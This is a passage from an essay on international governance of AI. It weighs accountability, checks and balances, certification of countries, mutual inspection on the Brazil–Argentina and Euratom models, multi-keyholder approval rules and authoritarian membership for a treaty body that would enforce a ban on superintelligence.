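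Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replies that critics like Dahl hold international bodies to a standard that no country meets. Democracies don't put the approval of new medicines to a popular vote, for example. If an international body performs about as well as the national systems it partly replaces, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. By that test, an AI inspectorate should be compared with national surveillance agencies, which set a fairly low standard. But an AI treaty would include unelected governments, whereas Moravcsik's main example is the European Union, where elected governments and a parliament share control. He warns against generalising from it too quickly.

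In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) reject national democracy as a model for global accountability because no law defines a world electorate and few people think of themselves as belonging to one. In a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. Grant and Keohane therefore look for other ways to restrain power. They define accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and punish them if they haven't.

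The right to hold an oversight body to account could belong to the people its decisions affect or to whoever granted its power. In a national election these are the same people, since voters grant power and live under it. Internationally, the two groups can differ. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, although its decisions matter most to poor people who have no vote there. An AI inspectorate could likewise be fully accountable to the US and Chinese governments while giving no say to an engineer in Nairobi whose work it had stopped.

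Grant and Keohane list seven kinds of accountability that already operate in world politics. The last column applies each to an AI inspectorate.

| Kind | Who can impose a cost | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials | The director dismisses an inspector who copied private files |
| Supervisory | Member states | The governing council removes the director |
| Fiscal | Funders | A parliament withholds its country's contribution |
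| Legal | Courts | A judge orders the inspectorate to delete records |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Customers avoid a chip maker that hid a remote switch |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other inspectorates stop sharing information with one that leaks |
| Reputational | The public and peers | Newspapers expose an abuse, and scientists stop cooperating |

"Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (Grant and Keohane, 2005) concludes that multilateral organisations are more accountable than powerful states, because governments control the organisations' budgets and leaders. However, most of this accountability is to the strongest governments. In 2002, for example, member states exercised supervisory accountability when they dismissed José Bustani as head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, at the urging of the United States. Making an AI inspectorate more accountable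 in this sense would make it easier for powerful states to capture.

Accountability works only after the event, though the fear of punishment may deter abuse beforehand. Checks and balances work in advance, by requiring people with different interests to agree before anyone acts. An AI treaty would need both, because a court can order an inspectorate to delete a file but can't undo an air strike. Some members would also be too powerful to punish. According to *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, accountability requires both information and the ability to impose sanctions, and even with perfect information nobody could do much to the United States or China.

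### When a global body has a right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that the consent of states is not enough to make a global body legitimate, meaning that it has a right to make rules and penalize violations, because a government that oppresses its people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies matters more, but weak democracies often join because staying out would harm them too much. The MIRI draft would create the same pressure, because a country outside the treaty would have trouble buying chips.

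In place of consent alone, they propose three tests:

- The body does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a body is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want it to publish enough information for critics to judge it, to justify its more controversial policies in public, and to let critics challenge the standards as well as the results. They would presume a body illegitimate if it persistently withheld that information.

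An AI inspectorate could meet much of this demand without revealing how to train a model. It could publish how many people it interviewed and on what grounds, how often it was wrong, and how many complaints it upheld. The need to keep chip designs secret does not justify withholding these figures.

Buchanan and Keohane also allow that a body that fails one or two of their tests might still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough and the body had the means and the will to reform. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence could easily claim this exception, because they think the alternative is extinction, but a tyrant could claim it just as easily. Requiring a will to reform is the best protection against misuse, but only if somebody outside the body judges whether that will exists.

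### Separate powers, courts, end dates and assemblies

Several institutional designs might help an AI treaty pass these tests. The table compares five of them.

| Design | Capture | Mission creep | Redress | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies to detect, judge and punish | Harder, unless the same states control them all | One body can expose another | Only if the judges hear individuals | Decisions take longer |
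| Court open to individuals | Depends on who appoints the judges | Judges can forbid new uses | Strong | Court orders could delay urgent action |
| Sunset clause | Weaker members gain influence at renewal | Forces a regular review | None | The ban itself may lapse |
| Parliamentary or citizens' assembly | Dilutes governments' control | Publicity, but little power | Can hear complaints but not settle them | Small risk if it only advises |
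| Certification of countries | Strong states may get lenient ratings | Moves the danger to national police | Depends on national courts | Small risk, as national regulators can act alone |

*A Narrow Path* keeps its judges separate from its rule-making commission. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat rule-setting, enforcement and verification as distinct stages of one process, which a single agency could run. The MIRI draft, as described by Scher and colleagues, puts divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and legal compliance in one technical body under one director. A researcher who thought the research division had treated her unfairly would find that the legal division answered to the same director.

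It is easy to make oversight bodies look separate on an organisation chart, but three bodies whose heads depend on the same two governments for their jobs are effectively one body. They are separate only if each body has different people who appoint its head, pay its staff and can dismiss them.

Real separation can also leave violations unpunished. IAEA inspectors, for instance, report violations to a political body that is free to do nothing. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a veto can protect themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI institutions include a way to prevent this. That is the right aim, but the Soviet Union would not give up its veto over punishment for atomic violations in 1946, and today's great powers seem no more willing to accept penalties they cannot block.

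*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of nuclear inspections as strong because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. If two inspectors disagree, a third can take another sample. Judges in an AI case would sometimes have chip records to examine, but a case about what a researcher intended would depend on whom they believed. Independent judges and the right of the accused to respond therefore matter more for research restrictions than for chip restrictions.

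Very few AI proposals let individuals go to court. The tribunal in *A Narrow Path* comes closest. European courts did more for people on the UN's terrorist list than the list's Ombudsperson could. To meet the usual objection that court cases take years while a training run may take weeks, a treaty could let inspectors seal a data centre at once and require a hearing within days. Police in many countries can similarly arrest someone without a warrant but must then bring her before a judge. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner would lose a few days of computing.

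Buchanan and Keohane suggest that an institution's members might periodically reaffirm its founding treaty. The satellite organisation Intelsat, Forethought's model for a joint AI project, is an encouraging precedent. It began in 1964 under temporary agreements that gave an American company about 61 percent of the votes, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. It had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to bargain with those that had them.

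A single end date also treats all powers alike. Limits on chips could run for a long time, because an accidental lapse would be dangerous, while the power to question researchers could expire every two years unless members renewed it. Officials would have to defend their most intrusive power most often. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to tighten compute limits quickly, and cite European law, which lets the European Commission do this without a full vote of parliament. Speed makes sense because algorithms improve quickly, but each tightening puts more people under surveillance, so it should probably lapse unless elected politicians confirm it within a few months.

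The lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed a global parliament in 2000, but Grant and Keohane call such ideas "premature at best". Recent AI proposals are more modest. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls for independent oversight bodies with fair representation for countries outside the West. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes wide participation in setting the agenda and writing the rules, with the UN climate convention as one model. These ideas would weaken a cartel of great powers. However, the climate convention normally works by consensus, so a few oil exporters can hold up decisions by nearly two hundred countries.

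A citizens' assembly avoids some of the problems of a parliament because its members are chosen by lottery. In 2021, organisers used a lottery to pick a hundred people from around the world to discuss climate change before the Glasgow summit. Governments were free to ignore the result, and most of them did. An assembly that only advised an AI inspectorate would probably still be useful, because people without security clearance could ask officials to explain themselves, although members from dictatorships might not dare to.

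Dividing oversight among more bodies can also slow decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which favours checks and balances for AI, warns that large organisations that divide AI oversight in this way risk creating more and more committees while decisions stall. Delay is worse for a treaty than for a company's ethics board, because a state that loses patience may bomb a data centre rather than wait for a decision.

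### Certifying countries instead of policing them

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023). It works roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them.
3. An international organisation checks whether the country's regulation is adequate, and certifies the country if it is. It does not license individual companies.
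4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.

Countries then have a strong commercial reason to join, and the central organisation needs no police. A company that disputes a decision can go to its own national courts. Aviation works similarly. The United States, for example, assesses whether another country's aviation authority meets international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to American airports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also takes the aviation and shipping organisations as models.

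*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases through which governments might move toward international oversight, each useful even if the next never happens. National AI safety institutes would first test the leading models, then build a network for sharing information. Governments would agree on safeguards at summits and align their laws. The institutes would then compare companies' claims with independent findings and try out remote monitoring. Finally, they would run trial inspections of data centres to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

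According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson's 2025 proposal instead calls for the UN to convene an international AI agency, with immediate talks between the United States and China so that a first version of the agency exists by 2028. This would be faster if it worked, but the agency would have to recruit the countries hardest to persuade before it had a track record to reassure them.

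Certification greatly reduces the risk of a world government, but it does little about repression within countries and may encourage it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries and publishes lists of those that fall short. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law it presented as a response to the Task Force's criticism. Much of the law concerned charities and other associations, and it let the interior minister suspend their staff during terrorism investigations. The Task Force had not asked for a crackdown on civil society, and in 2023 it revised its standard on non-profit organisations to discourage excessive measures.

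An AI certifier could grade countries on restraint as well as strictness in enforcing the treaty. A country would lose marks for using its AI laws to question journalists, just as it would for ignoring illegal data centres. The certifier's members might still be reluctant to fail a government that misused these laws but enforced the ban well.

Lenient regulators are the opposite danger. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with few requirements, and shipping remains reasonably safe partly because ports inspect foreign ships themselves. AI companies may also look for lenient evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that companies are rushing to sign agreements with evaluators they have chosen, before anyone has settled how such evaluators should be funded or what access they need. If a country's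 certificate depended on these evaluators' reports, companies would be choosing their own inspectors.

The approach is also less suited to a ban than to ordinary regulation. Trager et al.'s proposal covers only civilian AI, so a military project would be exempt. And a certifier reviews a country's regulator every few years, which is enough for airlines but would miss a single secret training run.

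### Rivals who inspect each other

Under federated oversight, several national or regional bodies check one another, with no central authority above them all. This is close to Deudney's idea of mutual restraint. Nuclear inspection offers two working examples.

Brazil and Argentina were rivals that each developed uranium enrichment in secret under military governments. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

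Each plant reports its nuclear material to its national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC. The agency then sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina. Most of them normally work for their own country's nuclear institutions, so they know what a false account might look like. Each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission. ABACC has no power to punish anyone, but if one country commits a serious breach, the other can suspend the agreement and notify the UN and the Organization of American States.

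This works because the two countries inspect each other. Argentine inspectors who behaved badly in Brazil could expect Brazilian inspectors to do the same in Argentina. The design also depends on the IAEA, which inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions, because two friendly governments could agree to overlook each other's violations. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing all of its centrifuges at Resende, saying that it had to protect commercial secrets, and the two sides took months to agree on how much the inspectors could see.

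The MIRI draft only partly resembles ABACC. American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres, but they would also inspect every other country's, and no other country would inspect theirs. Reciprocity restrains ABACC, and under the MIRI draft it would protect the United States and China from each other but give Brazil no such protection. Regional pairs or groups would be closer to ABACC. India and Pakistan, for example, could inspect each other, with an independent agency checking a sample of sites.

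The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, gives a regional body much stronger powers. Its 1957 treaty lets inspectors from the European Commission go to any place, see any data and speak to any person whose work involves civilian nuclear material. If someone refuses them entry, they can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Euratom shows that an inspectorate can act quickly and still be subject to a judge.

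The Commission can also punish companies directly. Its penalties range from a warning to withdrawing a company's nuclear material, and include putting the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside management on a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, after lapses in its control of nuclear material. The company was able to challenge the decision in court, though it lost.

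Euratom depends on conditions that an AI treaty would lack. Its members accept a common court, trade heavily with one another and are all supposed to be democracies. It also leaves out military material, so France's nuclear weapons are exempt. Other countries were unwilling to rely on its findings alone. While negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected to letting a group of Western allies inspect themselves. In 1973 Euratom agreed that the IAEA would verify its findings, so both federations ended up with an outside inspector.

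### How many people should have to agree?

Many of these designs require several parties to approve an action. Petrie and colleagues, for example, describe chips that would start a large new training run only if several states approved. A simple model shows that the number of approvals required matters a good deal.

Suppose each keyholder independently approves an abusive action with probability 0.2 and blocks a justified one with probability 0.1. If three of five must approve, an abusive action goes ahead when three, four or all five say yes. The probability is

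10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5,

or about 0.058. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four keyholders out of five. A similar sum gives the chance that at least three block a justified action. The last column assumes that three of the five always vote together, and that this bloc is as likely to approve an abuse as one person would be.

| Approvals needed | Abusive action approved | Justified action blocked | Abusive action approved if three of five vote together |
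|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 10% | – |
| Two of two | 4% | 19% | – |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% | 20% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 41% | 0.8% |

Requiring two keyholders to agree, as on MIRI's Executive Council, prevents most abuse but also blocks nearly a fifth of justified actions. Requiring three of five prevents much more abuse than a single keyholder does and blocks far fewer justified actions. Requiring all five almost eliminates abuse but blocks two-fifths of justified actions. Buterin's proposal, which requires all three signatures, would fall between the two-keyholder and five-keyholder rules on both measures.

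All of this assumes that keyholders decide independently. If three of the five form a bloc, they can satisfy a three-of-five rule without the other two, and the chance of abuse is back to 20 percent. A bloc can form without a conspiracy if three allied governments trade votes, depend on the same country for chips or rely on the same false intelligence report. Grant and Keohane similarly argue that in networks of officials from different countries, collusion is more likely than restraint without diversity among the officials.

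Fear can have a similar effect. Suppose a terrible accident leaves each of five keyholders with a 60 percent chance of approving an abusive action. At least three would then approve it about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if one person decided alone. Requiring a majority improves decisions only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

An abuser can also keep asking. At 5.8 percent per request, a dozen independent requests would have about an even chance of getting at least one approval. Keyholders should therefore see earlier refusals, and a treaty could make an applicant wait before trying again.

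The figures of 0.2 and 0.1 are invented, so drafters cannot use the table to choose a rule. It does suggest that choosing keyholders who disagree is more valuable than adding keyholders. A judge, a delegate from a citizens' assembly and officials from two rival alliances would be harder to unite than five foreign ministers. The threshold could also rise with the potential harm. Inspecting a building, where a mistake is an inconvenience, might need two approvals, and attacking it might need four.

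### What the public would accept

Polls suggest many people would support strict international limits on AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a British YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60 percent favoured banning AI smarter than humans. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which does not campaign for such limits, gave American voters arguments for and against an international agency to monitor and inspect large AI projects. Roughly three-quarters then supported the agency.

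None of these polls measures whether people would accept the powers that enforcement might need. A respondent who approves of "inspections" is probably thinking of a distant data centre rather than a foreign official interviewing a relative about her doctoral thesis. Support could also fall once people understood the drawbacks, or rise after an accident.

Survey experiments are more informative about procedure, because researchers randomly vary the description people read. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked people in 17 countries about a world government. Responses were generally favourable, except among Americans. Support was higher when the description said the government would be democratic or would deal only with global issues. In another experiment, Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera showed different designs for the United Nations to people in six countries, including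 China, Russia and the United States. On average, people were quite open to a UN with more authority and liked giving elected representatives a role beside governments.

These experiments weren't about AI, and participants didn't have to live under the institutions they judged. But the results suggest that an assembly and a narrow mandate would make a treaty body more popular as well as safer. Drafters who leave out such features to win over governments may be losing some public support. Popularity is not the same as legitimacy, however. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish a body's right to rule from the belief that it has one, and a frightened public could easily believe that an abusive body has that right.

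### Members that are not democracies

An AI ban would fail without China, which is a one-party state. Buchanan and Keohane think that consent from such a government adds no legitimacy, and they reject requiring every state's consent because that would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Democracies could go ahead with most global institutions without authoritarian states, but not with an AI treaty, so the practical question is what an authoritarian member should be allowed to control.

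The UN's experience with human rights is a warning that governments can end up sitting on the bodies meant to oversee them. Governments known for abusing their citizens sat on its Commission on Human Rights, and Libya chaired it in 2003. In 2006 the UN replaced the Commission with a council whose members need the votes of a majority of the General Assembly, but repressive governments have continued to win seats. Such members have an obvious interest in weak supervision of how countries treat their own people.

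Interpol is a more hopeful precedent, but also a more frightening one. It passes police requests among 196 member countries, democratic and authoritarian, including "red notices" that ask police to find and arrest somebody. Its constitution forbids political cases, but governments have repeatedly used red notices against exiles. The victims can apply to an independent commission, which can order Interpol to delete the notices. In 2018 the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa learned that Interpol had removed the notice China had obtained against him many years earlier. So an international body can give individuals redress against an authoritarian member, even if it comes late.

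In September of the same year, Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, who was also a Chinese vice-minister, disappeared on a visit to China. Chinese authorities said they were investigating him for bribery, Interpol received his resignation, and a court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. He may have been guilty, but no official with family or property in such a country can be fully independent of its government, even if his contract guarantees independence.

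A court helps less when a member is determined to ignore it. From 1998, Russians could take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, and many thousands did. Russia often paid the compensation but rarely changed the practices that had led to the cases, and in 2015 it passed a law allowing its own constitutional court to reject the rulings. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russians then lost the right to bring new cases. Expulsion would work even less well as a punishment under an AI treaty, because it would release the offender from inspection. The OPCW's treatment of Syria, which lost its vote but remained bound by its obligations, is a better model.

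The most workable compromise may be to give an authoritarian government a full vote on chips and training limits, where its consent is essential, and much less say in cases about individuals. Chinese officials could help decide how many chips a data centre in Texas may run, but they could not see the names of researchers outside China or vote on whether to question them. American officials would accept the same limits for researchers outside the United States, which would make the arrangement easier to defend in Beijing. Judges whom neither country could dismiss would handle cases about individuals in a separate office.

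This would protect foreigners from the Chinese government but would do very little for a researcher in Shanghai. The police there could question her under national law and call it treaty compliance. The other members could promise asylum to informants, as the MIRI draft does, and also to anyone a government falsely accused of forbidden research. But she would still have to leave the country, and the police might already have taken her passport.
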